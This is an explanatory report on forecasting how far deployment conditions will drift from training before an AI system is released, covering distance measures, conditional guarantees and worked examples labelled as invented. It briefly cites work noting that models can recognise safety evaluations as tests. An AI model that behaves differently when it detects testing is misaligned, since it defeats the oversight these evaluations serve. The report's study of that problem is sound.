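# Forecasting how far deployment conditions will differ from training before an AI system is released

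## What deployment shift is and why it must be forecast

Deployment shift is the difference between the conditions in which a developer trains and tests an AI system and those the system encounters in use. Machine-learning papers usually call it distribution shift or dataset shift. A system that scores well on a test can do worse with real users because their requests differ from those in the test, or because the world has changed since then.

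Training conditions are the examples, tasks and feedback that shape the system. Test conditions are the questions, simulated users and tools the developer uses to evaluate it. Deployment conditions are everything that affects its behaviour after release: who sends requests, what they want, which tools the system can reach and what it may do with them. Training and test conditions are often similar because developers usually build a test by holding back part of the training data. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that standard methods such as cross-validation assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, and so miss differences between training and deployment. The gap between test and deployment matters most for safety claims because those claims rest on test results.

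In this invented example, a developer sorts the requests to a general assistant into five classes and measures how often the assistant fails in each. The last column gives a rough weight for how bad one failure is, where a botched piece of writing counts as 1.

| Class of request | Share of requests in testing | Failure rate | Harm per failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 40% | 1% | 1 |
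| General questions | 30% | 1% | 1 |
| Coding | 20% | 2% | 2 |
| Health questions | 8% | 5% | 10 |
| Actions in the user's accounts | 2% | 10% | 50 |

The column of shares is the assistant's usage profile, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Out of 10,000 requests with this profile, 170 fail (1.7%), causing 1,550 units of harm in total. Suppose the developer wants to claim a failure rate below 2%.

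### The kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) gives the example of a model for diagnosing heart disease, built from a study of mostly middle-aged and older men. The general population has more women and young people, but a given set of symptoms, age and sex still points to the same diagnosis. For the assistant, a flu season that doubles the share of health questions would be a covariate shift.

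In a conditional shift, the outcome or right answer changes for a given input. If a drug regulator lowers a recommended dose, the old answer becomes wrong, and nothing in the question reveals the change. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe a less obvious cause. A music-streaming service predicts which customers will cancel, partly from how much they listen. If a step that joins two data tables fails, active listeners are recorded as having zero activity. The training data also included customers with zero activity, but a recorded zero no longer indicates the same risk of cancelling.

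Real changes often combine more than one kind of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) note in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an epidemic changes how many patients have a disease, while mutations and partially effective vaccines change the symptoms it produces.

A changed mix of user groups often amounts to a covariate shift, since new users bring new requests. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) manually reviewed requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found that heavy users tended to send repetitive, templated prompts, while light users covered a wider range of subjects. The right answer to the same request can also depend on the user, as when a nurse and a distressed teenager each ask about the maximum dose of a painkiller. If the assistant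 cannot tell who is asking, a change in the mix of groups works like a conditional shift.

Inputs of a type never seen in testing need separate treatment. A developer can estimate what would happen if health questions tripled, because the test contains health questions to reweight, but a sixth class of request would have no failure rate in the table. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that an analyst can change the rates of events in the data but cannot evaluate situations absent from it. Their example is a model tested on emergency-department records and then used in intensive care, where events occur that cannot occur in an emergency department.

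Changes to tools matter for agents, which are systems that act through software over many steps. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools in a synthetic sandbox, then altered the tools. Some alterations only renamed a tool. Others changed a tool's behaviour but kept its familiar name, or reversed the order in which two tools depended on each other. For a version trained on demonstrations, accuracy fell by about 50 points when a familiar tool's new description forbade its use, and by 28 points when dependencies were reversed. The model is small by late-2026 standards, so these figures are a poor guide to current products. Errors compound because a mistake at one step enters the history on which the agent bases every later step. This mechanism probably carries over to current products better than the figures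 do.

Permissions can change too. An agent that misreads a request to clear out old files will only produce a wrong list if it has read-only access, but the same mistake will lead it to delete the wrong folder if it can delete files.

Finally, the release itself can change deployment conditions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a special difficulty of agents, because their actions alter their surroundings and create feedback loops. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could fail catastrophically, adds that a system can alter the situations it encounters even when the rules of its environment stay fixed. In the assistant's case, early users find that account actions mostly work and give it more of them to do, which raises the 2% share. Traffic records from before the release cannot contain this effect, though records of earlier releases may contain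 something similar.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes what changes, when it changes, and what then appears in the data or in performance. A useful forecast needs to include timing as well as the kind of change, because 5% account actions in the first week and 5% after a year are different predictions.

### Shift, performance loss and harm

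How far conditions move, how much performance falls and how much harm follows are separate quantities, and a large change in one need not bring a large change in the others. Suppose that after release 30 percentage points of the assistant's traffic move from writing to general questions. The failure rate stays at 1.7% and the harm at 1,550 units, because the two classes of request have the same failure rate and the same harm per failure.

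Now suppose instead that only 3 percentage points of requests move, from writing to account actions. Failures rise only from 170 to 197 per 10,000 requests, so the developer's claim of less than 2% is still true. But harm nearly doubles, from 1,550 to 3,047, even though this shift is one-tenth the size of the previous one.

Measurements on real data also show that a detected shift doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran 15 existing shift detectors on models that make predictions from tables of data. On an income dataset, 12 of the 15 raised an alarm essentially every time, although accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the shifted data. On a forest-cover dataset, accuracy fell by 83.5 points. According to the paper, accuracy changes only to the extent that cases move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, whereas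 a detector that looks at inputs reacts to movement anywhere. The paper's own detector raised no alarm on the income data but raised false alarms on several other harmless shifts.

Seegmiller and Preum found a larger performance loss under the smaller of two shifts. They trained models on one set of user requests, tested them on another, and compared each with a second model trained on requests like those in the test. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, requests from different user groups scored 0.61 and requests from different periods scored 0.54, so the shift between groups was smaller. Yet the models lost 87% of comparisons across user groups and 44% across periods. Part of that gap comes from the study design, because in the time comparison both models were trained on data from the same early months and so had more in common. I would not attribute the full twofold gap to differences between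 users, but the ordering is a reason not to use measured distance as a stand-in for performance loss.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a constructed example in which the correct answer for each input stays the same and the inputs shift only slightly by a standard measure, yet the classifier that performs best on the training data fails completely in the new setting.

The research literature doesn't clearly separate performance loss from harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful when it raises the model's average error by more than a chosen tolerance, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the word in much the same way. That average can reflect how serious each error is, if someone supplies the weights. If all errors are weighted equally, the 3-point move into account actions would probably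 be classified as benign.

### Forecasting before release and detecting afterwards

Detection starts once the system is in use. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method computes an upper bound on the error rate under test conditions, then updates a lower bound on the error rate in use as outcomes arrive. It issues a warning when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a set tolerance. The chance of ever giving a false warning stays below a level fixed in advance, and this guarantee holds for any form of shift.

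Detection doesn't need such restrictions because it observes failures, but it can only do so after they happen. Outcomes can also arrive late. Leest and colleagues mention loan defaults, which take months to appear, and fraud that is discovered only when a customer complains. A developer deciding whether to give an assistant access to users' accounts needs an estimate before any of this evidence exists.

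A forecast of deployment shift is an estimate, made before release, of how far and in what way conditions will differ from training, preferably with probabilities. Ordinary pre-release testing is a weak substitute. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most safety evaluations cover too little, do not represent real use, and are recognisable to the model as tests, so they give limited evidence of how often bad behaviour will occur after release.

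### Why a guarantee needs a limit on shift

A developer would not need the forecast if they could build a system, or a test, that is reliable under any shift. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) state that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible, citing Sutter and colleagues. Sutter and colleagues do call the general problem "hopeless" in one sentence of their introduction, but they don't prove it there.

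Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming a pure covariate shift is not enough for any learning algorithm to succeed if it has no correct answers from the new setting. It also needs assumptions that tie the two settings together. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a similar result for measuring performance in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone with complete knowledge of the training distribution and the deployment inputs cannot determine an arbitrary model's accuracy in deployment unless assumptions about the shift settle what the right answers are.

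A small calculation shows why. A clinic's model flags flu in every patient with a fever. Among 1,000 patients in the test, 100 have flu, 90 of them with a fever, and 900 do not, 180 of them with a fever. The model is wrong about 190 patients, or 19%. After release, 550 of every 1,000 patients have a fever. There are at least two explanations:

- Flu has spread, and produces fever as often as before. Then 500 patients have flu and 500 do not, and the model is wrong about 150 of them, or 15%.
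- The clinic has opened a walk-in desk for fevers, and a fever indicates flu as often as before, in one case out of three. Then the model is wrong about 373 patients, or 37%.

The inputs are identical in both cases, so only knowledge of the cause can show whether the error rate has improved or nearly doubled. Before release, a developer has even less information, because the 550 fevers have not yet been observed.

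Leest and colleagues saw the same thing in an experiment with the music-streaming data. They tested one estimation method that assumes the population has changed and another that assumes the records have changed but the outcomes have not. They measured each method's error in estimating the model's F1 score, a summary of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. When customers' behaviour changed, the population method was off by 0.01 and the records method by 0.41. When a data join failed, the population method was off by 0.16 and the records method by 0.05. When both changes happened at once, the errors were 0.11 and 0.36, and assuming no change in performance gave a smaller error than either method, 0.06.

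If the assistant's usage profile can shift without limit, every request could be an account action, and the failure rate would be 10%. If the right answers can also change without limit, the failure rate could be 100%. A guarantee that holds under every possible shift therefore can't rule out any failure rate.

A useful promise has to be a conditional guarantee, meaning a performance claim that holds only if deployment shift stays within a stated amount. If the failure rate within each class stays as measured, the worst possible shift moves traffic from a class that fails 1% of the time to the one that fails 10% of the time. Each point of traffic that moves this way adds 0.09 points to the overall failure rate. The developer has 0.3 points to spare, so the failure rate stays below the claimed 2% for any shift smaller than about 3.3 points. That figure is the breakdown value, the smallest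 shift at which the guarantee no longer meets the required standard. The amount of shift the developer chooses to allow for is the assumed shift. The claim holds for an assumed shift of 3 points but not for one of 5, because the failure rate could then reach 2.15%.

The condition about failure rates within each class matters just as much. If new medical guidance raised the failure rate on health questions from 5% to 15%, the overall rate would reach 2.5% even if the usage profile stayed the same.

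Assuming a very large shift to be safe has drawbacks. Li and colleagues analyse a training method that guards against every distribution within a set distance of the training data. Deployment may fall outside that distance if it is too small, but if it is too large, the system performs worse because it guards against conditions that never occur. For a system that is already finished, assuming too large a shift makes the guarantee too weak to support a release. For example, the assistant's worst-case failure rate for a 30-point move is 4.4%, although the harmless 30-point move described earlier left the rate at 1.7%.

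A developer could publish how the failure rate changes with the size of the shift instead of picking a single value. Li and colleagues also study a similar method, which sets no maximum distance and instead limits how fast losses grow as conditions move away from the training data. Publishing the whole relation is more informative than a single number, but whoever decides on the release must still judge which part of it applies, and that judgement is a forecast even if nobody writes it down.

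Developers can often start forecasting with only partial knowledge of deployment conditions. In the heart-disease example, Sutter and colleagues assume the developer knows that the average age in the general population is between 40 and 45, and they use that range to narrow down the distributions the model might face.

### The order of the work

The developer first chooses a measure of shift, because "3 points" means nothing until the classes and the way of counting movement between them are fixed. The developer then gathers evidence from records of past drift, recorded requests replayed through the new model, incident reports, expert judgement and, once a staged release begins, the first real traffic. The developer uses this evidence to set a value for the assumed shift, ideally before anyone has calculated the breakdown value, since a team that knows it needs a number below 3.3 will be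 tempted to choose its estimate to fit. The report then gives the guarantee together with the assumed shift and the grounds for it. After release, the developer scores the forecast against what happened, which is possible only if the forecast gave a quantity, a date and a range that can be checked against usage records.

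## Choosing a measure of shift that a guarantee can use

A measure of shift is useful for a conditional guarantee only if the developer can convert an amount of shift into a limit on how much performance can worsen, and someone can forecast that amount before release. Total variation, f-divergences, Wasserstein-type distances and ratios of class shares all allow the conversion, but they differ a great deal in how well they can be forecast.

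Suppose the developer of the assistant prepares a new version that offers account actions as a limited preview, expected to make up 0.2% of use. The developer now counts only serious failures, such as dangerous medical advice or a deleted folder, and wants to claim with 95% confidence that they will occur at most 5 times per 1,000 requests. The new version passes all 3,000 of its tests.

| Class of request | Tests, all passed | Share of tests and of expected use |
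| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 1,500 | 50% |
| General questions | 720 | 24% |
| Coding | 540 | 18% |
| Health questions | 234 | 7.8% |
| Actions in the user's accounts | 6 | 0.2% |

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) uses these test counts for a system with five unnamed classes. The paper is about the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. This report adds the class names and the tolerance of 5 per 1,000.

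### Total variation

The total variation distance between two sets of conditions is the largest difference in the probability of any event. For usage profiles, it equals the fraction of requests that would have to change class to turn one profile into the other. The 3-point and 30-point moves in the previous section were therefore distances of 0.03 and 0.30.

Much of the research on guarantees under shift concerns prediction sets. The model returns a list of answers that should contain the right one with a stated probability, called the coverage, such as 95%. The usual method is conformal prediction. The developer takes examples not used in training, scores how badly each right answer fits the model's output, and finds the threshold that 95% of the scores fall below. For a new input, the list contains every answer that scores below the threshold.

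Coverage is the probability of an event, so it falls by at most the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. A 95% guarantee becomes a 92% guarantee under a shift of 0.03. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) applies this result to software that solves planning problems, such as where to build facilities. The method stops the search early, with a 95% probability that the solution is within 0.1% of the best one. If new problems come from a distribution at most ρ away from that of the calibration problems, the probability is still at least 95% minus ρ. Similarly, if the loss on any request lies between 0 and some maximum, the average loss rises by at most that maximum times the distance.

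The guarantee holds whatever causes the shift, including the release itself. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) analyzes the case where a developer calibrates on data collected under an old model, then releases a new one to which people respond differently. If the calibration data are independent of the new model, coverage changes by at most the total variation distance between the data distributions the two models produce.

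This generality makes the guarantee weak when failures are rare, because in the worst case every request that moves becomes a failure. The first version of the assistant failed on 1.7% of requests, so a 3-point shift raises the limit to 4.7%. The limit of 1.97% in the previous section depended on each class keeping its own failure rate. Without that condition, the guarantee keeps the failure rate below 2% only for shifts smaller than 0.3 points, instead of 3.3.

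Total variation between usage profiles is easy to forecast, since a developer can compute past values from counts of requests per class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls the distance between full distributions impractical to estimate without knowing the probability densities, which nobody knows for text. The profile distance can't replace the full distance, because sorting requests into classes hides any change within a class and so can make the distance look smaller than it is.

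One way around this is to compare scores instead of requests. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of two sets of scores. This distance is often much smaller than total variation, so the guarantee is usually tighter. A forecaster would need scores for correct answers from several past periods, which means paying people to label old traffic.

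### f-divergence balls

Total variation depends only on how many requests move, while an f-divergence can also depend on how common the outcomes they move to were before. An f-divergence takes the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, applies a convex function f that is zero when the ratio is 1, and averages the results using the old probabilities. The function f(t) = (t − 1)²/2 gives the chi-square divergence, and f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both penalise large ratios heavily.

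If 10 percentage points of the assistant's traffic move from writing to general questions, the chi-square divergence between the profiles is 0.031. If the same 10 points move from writing to account actions, the divergence is 2.51, about 80 times as large, although total variation is 0.10 in both cases.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, consider every distribution whose divergence from the calibration data is at most ρ. Researchers call this set a ball of radius ρ. The paper works out the lowest coverage anywhere in the ball, and the problem turns out to be simple because only two outcomes matter: the right answer is in the list or it isn't. Suppose coverage is b under test conditions and z after the shift. The smallest divergence that can produce this change is

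b · f(z/b) + (1 − b) · f((1 − z)/(1 − b)).

The worst-case coverage is the smallest z that keeps this expression at or below ρ. For the chi-square divergence, the expression simplifies to (z − b)² / (2b(1 − b)). Setting it equal to ρ and solving for z gives

worst-case coverage = b − √(2ρb(1 − b)),

or zero if the result is negative. With a nominal coverage of 95%, the worst case is about 91.9% at ρ = 0.01 and 85.3% at ρ = 0.1. Nothing about the model or the data enters the formula except b.

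Cauchois and colleagues print this formula with the divergence defined by f(t) = (t − 1)², but the factor of 2 under the square root belongs with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2. Under their printed definition the 2 disappears, and worst-case coverage at ρ = 0.1 is 88.1%. In this example, a guarantee that gives ρ without f is therefore ambiguous by about 3 percentage points of coverage.

A developer can also choose the coverage to guarantee under shift and solve the formula for the coverage needed on the test data. To keep 95% coverage everywhere in a chi-square ball of radius 0.01, the developer calibrates the prediction sets to cover 97.3% of the test data. For a radius of 0.1, the sets must cover 99.1%. This higher coverage requires prediction sets that list more answers.

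Forecasting ρ is difficult because few people have any intuition for whether next year's traffic will differ from this year's by 0.01 or by 0.1. Cauchois and colleagues describe the choice of f and ρ as a longstanding problem and propose ways to estimate ρ from data, which a later section covers. A developer with usage records can calculate past divergences between profiles, but the result depends mostly on the rarest classes, which have the fewest requests to count. If a class that had no tests appears in use, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

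### Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov distances

A Wasserstein distance depends on how far examples move. It suits shifts that change every input a little, such as when photographs are slightly darker or a sensor reads half a degree too high. In the version most common in guarantees, the distance is the farthest that any single example has to move.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that the mix of right answers stays the same and that the inputs for each right answer move no farther than a fixed distance. This nearly reverses the assumption about the assistant, that only the mix of requests changes.

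*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows both kinds of change. Every example may move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of examples may turn into anything. This Lévy–Prokhorov distance reduces to total variation when ε is zero and to the Wasserstein distance just described when ρ is zero.

When ε is measured on the scores, the worst-case coverage is F(q − ε) − ρ, where F(s) is the share of test scores at or below s and q is the threshold for the prediction set. Suppose 95% of test scores fall below the threshold and 93% fall below it by at least ε. If 2% of examples may also change arbitrarily (ρ = 0.02), the guaranteed coverage is 91%. If 5% or more may do so, no threshold can guarantee 95% coverage unless the prediction set includes every possible answer.

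Unlike the f-divergences, this distance stays finite when something entirely new appears. If 2% of the assistant's traffic were a sixth class of request, the developer could set ρ to 0.02 and assume that the assistant fails on all of them.

The difficulty again is forecasting the amounts. Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on photographs from wildlife cameras whose positions changed between the calibration and test data. Standard conformal prediction fell short of its 90% coverage target. With well-chosen values of ε and ρ, the robust version reached the target with lists of roughly 7 of the 182 possible labels. But the researchers found those values by trying many pairs and checking coverage on the shifted photographs, which a developer can't do before release. They leave choosing ε and ρ automatically to future work.

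The formula uses the shift in scores, so even with a correct forecast of how far the inputs move, the developer must still convert that distance into a shift in scores. In experiments with added image noise, the theoretical conversion rate was so cautious that Aolaritei and colleagues replaced it with a small value that worked in practice. For a chatbot, the developer would also have to define a distance between two requests. Two questions about a drug dose can differ by one digit and need opposite answers, so similar wording is not a reliable basis for a guarantee.

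### Ratios of class shares

The fourth measure is the largest ratio, across all classes, of a class's share of the usage profile to its share of the tests. If the failure rate within each class stays the same, the overall failure rate can rise by at most this factor.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive a guarantee of this kind for systems that pass every test. Engineers in their field use tests to support claims about failure rates, as with the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most 1 failure per 1,000 demands. The standard calculation behind such claims is valid only if each kind of demand makes up the same share of the tests as of real demands, and Bishop and Povyakalo's guarantee does not need that condition.

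The derivation starts from the fact that a clean test record rules out high failure rates only in the classes with many tests.

1. Let nᵢ be the number of tests in class i and qᵢ its unknown failure rate. The probability of passing all the tests in that class is (1 − qᵢ) to the power nᵢ. The probability of passing every test is the product over all classes.
2. Keep every combination of failure rates that would have produced a clean record with a probability of at least α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05.
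3. Let pᵢ be the share of class i in use. The overall failure rate is the sum of pᵢqᵢ, and the bound is the largest value of this sum among the combinations that remain.
4. Replace (1 − qᵢ) to the power nᵢ with exp(−nᵢqᵢ), which is never smaller. This lets in a few extra combinations, so the result errs on the side of caution. The condition in step 2 becomes: the sum of nᵢqᵢ is at most ln(1/α), which is about 3.0 at 95% confidence.
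5. Treat the 3.0 as a budget. A failure rate of qᵢ in class i costs nᵢqᵢ and adds pᵢqᵢ to the overall rate, so each unit of budget buys pᵢ/nᵢ. The worst case spends the whole budget on the class where pᵢ/nᵢ is largest.

The bound is therefore

max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

If the worst class has fewer than 3 tests, the budget would allow for a failure rate above 100%. The bound is still valid, but higher than it needs to be.

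When the usage profile matches the tests, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/3,000 in every class of the example. The bound is therefore 3.0/3,000, or about 1 failure per 1,000 requests, well below the tolerance of 5 per 1,000.

Now suppose that account actions grow from 0.2% to 10.2% of use, and writing shrinks by the same amount. Account actions had only 6 tests, so the bound becomes 0.102/6 × 3.0, or about 51 failures per 1,000. That is a 51-fold rise, equal to the ratio of the new share of account actions to the old. The approximation in step 4 overstates the bound when a class has so few tests. The exact bound is about 40 per 1,000, a 40-fold rise. Bishop and Povyakalo describe the loss as a reduction in the number of relevant tests. For the new profile, the 3,000 tests count as only about 59, because any larger set in the right proportions would need more than 6 tests of account actions.

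The bound exceeds 5 failures per 1,000 once the share of account actions rises above about 1.0%, or about 1.3% in the exact solution, so the guarantee fails long before that share reaches 10.2%. The 1% figure is the breakdown value for this release, and it corresponds to a total variation shift of less than one percentage point.

The next table compares the measures for two shifts of equal size in total variation. It assumes a true failure rate of 1 per 1,000 under test conditions and unchanged failure rates within each class. Each limit is the highest failure rate that a developer who knew only that measure's value could not rule out. The table omits Wasserstein-type distances because there is no natural distance between the classes.

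| | 10 points from writing to general questions | 10 points from writing to account actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Limit on failures per 1,000 | 101 | 101 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.031 | 2.51 |
| Limit on failures per 1,000 | 8.8 | 72 |
| Largest ratio of shares | 1.42 | 51 |
| Limit on failures per 1,000 | 1.4 | 51 |

For rare failures, the ratio gives the lowest limit in both cases and identifies the class responsible. It is also the easiest measure to explain to someone who has to forecast it. A product manager can use a plan or a past launch to judge whether account actions could reach five times their expected share.

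The ratio is still sensitive to errors in small shares. Bishop and Povyakalo describe a rare event with an estimated frequency of one in a million and an uncertainty of one in ten thousand. The bound could rise a hundredfold if the event were as frequent as that uncertainty allows. A forecast can therefore be rough for common classes, but it needs a carefully considered upper limit on the share of each rare class.

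The bound also relies on conditions that are easier to meet for a reactor than for an assistant. A protection system resets after every shutdown, so each test is independent of the last. The correct response to a simulated emergency is always to shut the reactor down, so a failure is obvious. For an assistant, a grader has to recognise a bad answer, and six invented account actions may not resemble the ones that users request. If any test fails, the formula no longer applies. Nuclear engineers then correct the software and restart the tests from zero, but an AI developer who expects some failures needs a different calculation.

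### What extra tests buy back

A developer who can't forecast the usage profile precisely can compensate by running more tests. Bishop and Povyakalo's rule is to add tests in proportion to the uncertainty. If a class's share of usage might grow by 10 percentage points and there are 3,000 tests in total, that class needs another 300.

Adding 300 tests for account actions increases the total by 10%, and the bound no longer rises if account actions reach 10.2% of use. Health questions then become the weak point, because a 10-point rise would take them to 17.8% of use with only 234 tests, giving a bound of 2.3 failures per 1,000. Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes increases the total by 50%, and the bound stays at 1 per 1,000 as long as no class grows by more than 10 points.

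The developer of the assistant needs much less than that, because the tolerance is 5 per 1,000. By the same formula, 56 more tests of account actions, making 62 in all, are enough to keep the bound below 5 per 1,000 when any class grows by up to 10 points. They add less than 2% to total testing and raise the breakdown value for account actions from 1% to just over 10%.

The formula is even more useful if the developer plans the tests from the start. A class with 600 tests contributes at most 5 failures per 1,000 even if it makes up all of the traffic. If the same 3,000 tests were spread evenly across the five classes, they would therefore support the claim for any mix, and the developer would not need to forecast the mix. However, the bound would be weaker if the expected profile turned out to be right, at 2.5 per 1,000 instead of 1. For a stricter target of 1 per 1,000, protection against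 every possible mix would take nearly 15,000 tests.

Protecting rare classes usually takes few extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system with 50 very infrequent classes and a minimum of 5 tests for each. The minimum adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to support a claim of 1 failure per 1,000 at 99% confidence. For an AI system, the main effort may be writing realistic tests for unusual requests, which the test count doesn't capture.

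Extra tests in the five classes, however many, don't protect against a sixth class or a change in what users ask for within a class, so both risks still have to be forecast.

### Abstract worst cases and named shifts

A limit on distance restricts the size of a shift but not what changes, so the worst case within the limit may be a shift that could never happen.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simulated hospital. A model predicts whether patients have a disease, partly from whether a doctor has ordered a laboratory test. Half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, and the model is right 75% of the time.

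They apply a method from Subbaswamy and colleagues that finds the fraction of the data on which a model performs worst while holding chosen features of the population fixed. Here the share of sick patients stays fixed and the testing policy may change. In the worst 20% of the data, doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, and the model's accuracy is 16%.

Choosing the worst 20% lets any combination of health and testing become up to five times as common. This seemingly moderate limit permits any testing policy. Even testing every healthy patient and no sick ones stays within it, because tested patients would rise from 27% to 100% of the healthy, a factor of 3.7, and untested sick patients would rise by the same factor.

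Thams and colleagues instead propose naming the mechanism that may change and describing the change with a few parameters. In the hospital, one parameter raises or lowers testing for everyone, and another changes it for sick patients only. The parameters act on the log-odds of a test, which is the logarithm of the probability of a test divided by the probability of no test. The developer finds the worst case within a range of parameter values, shows it to people who know the field, and narrows the range if they find the scenario unrealistic.

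With no limits on the parameters, this procedure finds the same absurd policy and the same 16% accuracy. Limiting how differently doctors can treat sick and healthy patients makes the worst case a hospital that tests nobody, with 50% accuracy. The last round allows only a general change in testing, which can fall by at most 20 percentage points. Worst-case accuracy is then 69%, close to the original 75%.

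Named shifts also have a direction, which a limit on distance doesn't capture. In this hospital, a small increase in testing slightly improves the model's predictions, while a decrease harms them.

When many mechanisms can change at once, trying every combination is impractical. Thams and colleagues use existing data to estimate how steeply the loss rises as each parameter moves away from zero and how that slope changes. They use these estimates to approximate the loss under shift, then search the approximation for the worst combination. They tested this method on a classifier of synthetic face images, with 31 shift parameters for attributes such as baldness and glasses. The shifts they found reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, a larger drop than they found by reweighting the data. The approximation is reliable only for small shifts.

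For the assistant, a named shift might be "we open account actions to all subscribers". One parameter, the increase in the log-odds of an account action, can describe this shift. An increase of 1.6 raises the share of account actions from 0.2% to about 1%, the breakdown value. Forecasters can compare that scenario with earlier launches, which they can't easily do with a chi-square radius.

The argument for broad sets is that developers often fail to identify in advance the shift that occurs. Cauchois and colleagues argue that a pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than more general changes, especially when unrecorded factors affect both the inputs and the outcomes. They cite a study that followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models still scored below their published accuracies, by 3% to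 15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet. Before seeing these results, a developer might well have expected no mechanism to change.

Cauchois and colleagues also reweighted the test portions of nine datasets along the direction in which their inputs already varied most. Prediction intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% often covered less than that, sometimes far less, even when the reweighting was mild. The shifts were simulated, but the results show that a model can be fragile to ordinary variation that no one would think to list as a scenario.

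Thams and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding weakness in their own method. If the named shifts leave out an important change, the worst case will look better than it should. They regard the two approaches as complementary. A developer notices at once when a set is too broad, because the guarantee is too weak to use, but a missing scenario makes the result look reassuring, so the mistake is discovered only after release.

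For a system like the assistant, a sensible choice is ratios of class shares, with limits set by named scenarios, plus a small total variation allowance for requests that fit none of the classes. The allowance substantially reduces the shift that the guarantee can tolerate. If 0.2% of requests may be of an unknown type and the developer assumes that all of them fail, they use up 2 of the 5 permitted failures per 1,000. With the original 3,000 tests, the share of account actions at which the guarantee breaks then falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

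## Forecasting from records of past drift

A developer who has kept counts of requests per class can use earlier drift to forecast drift for the next release. The forecast consists of a median and an upper limit, and the developer can test the method on past dates before relying on it.

1. Choose comparable periods. For a routine model update, ordinary quarters of the same product's use may be enough. For a release that adds a tool, earlier releases that added tools are a better guide. The developer should choose before seeing the shifts, because dropping an awkward quarter afterwards makes the forecast too narrow.
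2. Pick a past cut-off date and measure the shift between the usage profile just before it and the profile in a later window. Repeat this for many cut-off dates.
3. Sort the shifts by lead time, which is the time from the cut-off to the later window. A model that will stay in service for a year needs one-year shifts.
4. Run a backtest. At each cut-off, make the forecast using only what the developer knew then, and measure how far it missed. Do the same for the naive forecast, which predicts that the profile won't change.
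5. Take the median of the past shifts as the central forecast, and a high quantile, such as the value that 90% of them stay below, as a candidate for the assumed shift.

The naive forecast is that deployment conditions will match training. Its error is exactly the shift that occurs, so a record of past shifts is also a record of its errors. A more elaborate method is worth using only if its errors are smaller.

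Small samples exaggerate drift. If the developer classifies only 1,000 requests per window, two windows with the same true profile will differ by about 3 points of total variation on average, by chance. With 100,000 requests, the difference falls to about 0.3 points.

### An invented series

All the figures in this series are invented. They cover nine quarters in which older models ran the assistant. The last quarter matches the profile from the first example, with account actions at 2%. Account actions launched in the second summer.

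| Quarter | Writing | General | Coding | Health | Account actions | Shift from previous quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 52% | 20% | 20% | 8% | 0% | |
| Winter | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 2 points |
| Spring | 49% | 22% | 21% | 8% | 0% | 3 |
| Summer | 48% | 24% | 21% | 7% | 0% | 2 |
| Autumn | 46% | 26% | 20% | 8% | 0% | 3 |
| Winter | 45% | 26% | 19% | 10% | 0% | 2 |
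| Spring | 43% | 27% | 21% | 9% | 0% | 3 |
| Summer | 41% | 30% | 20% | 7% | 2% | 5 |
| Autumn | 40% | 30% | 20% | 8% | 2% | 1 |

Comparing every quarter with the ones that follow gives a distribution for each lead time.

| Lead time | Past shifts, in points | Median | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Two quarters | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 7 |
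| Four quarters | 6, 6, 6, 6, 8 | 6 | 8 |

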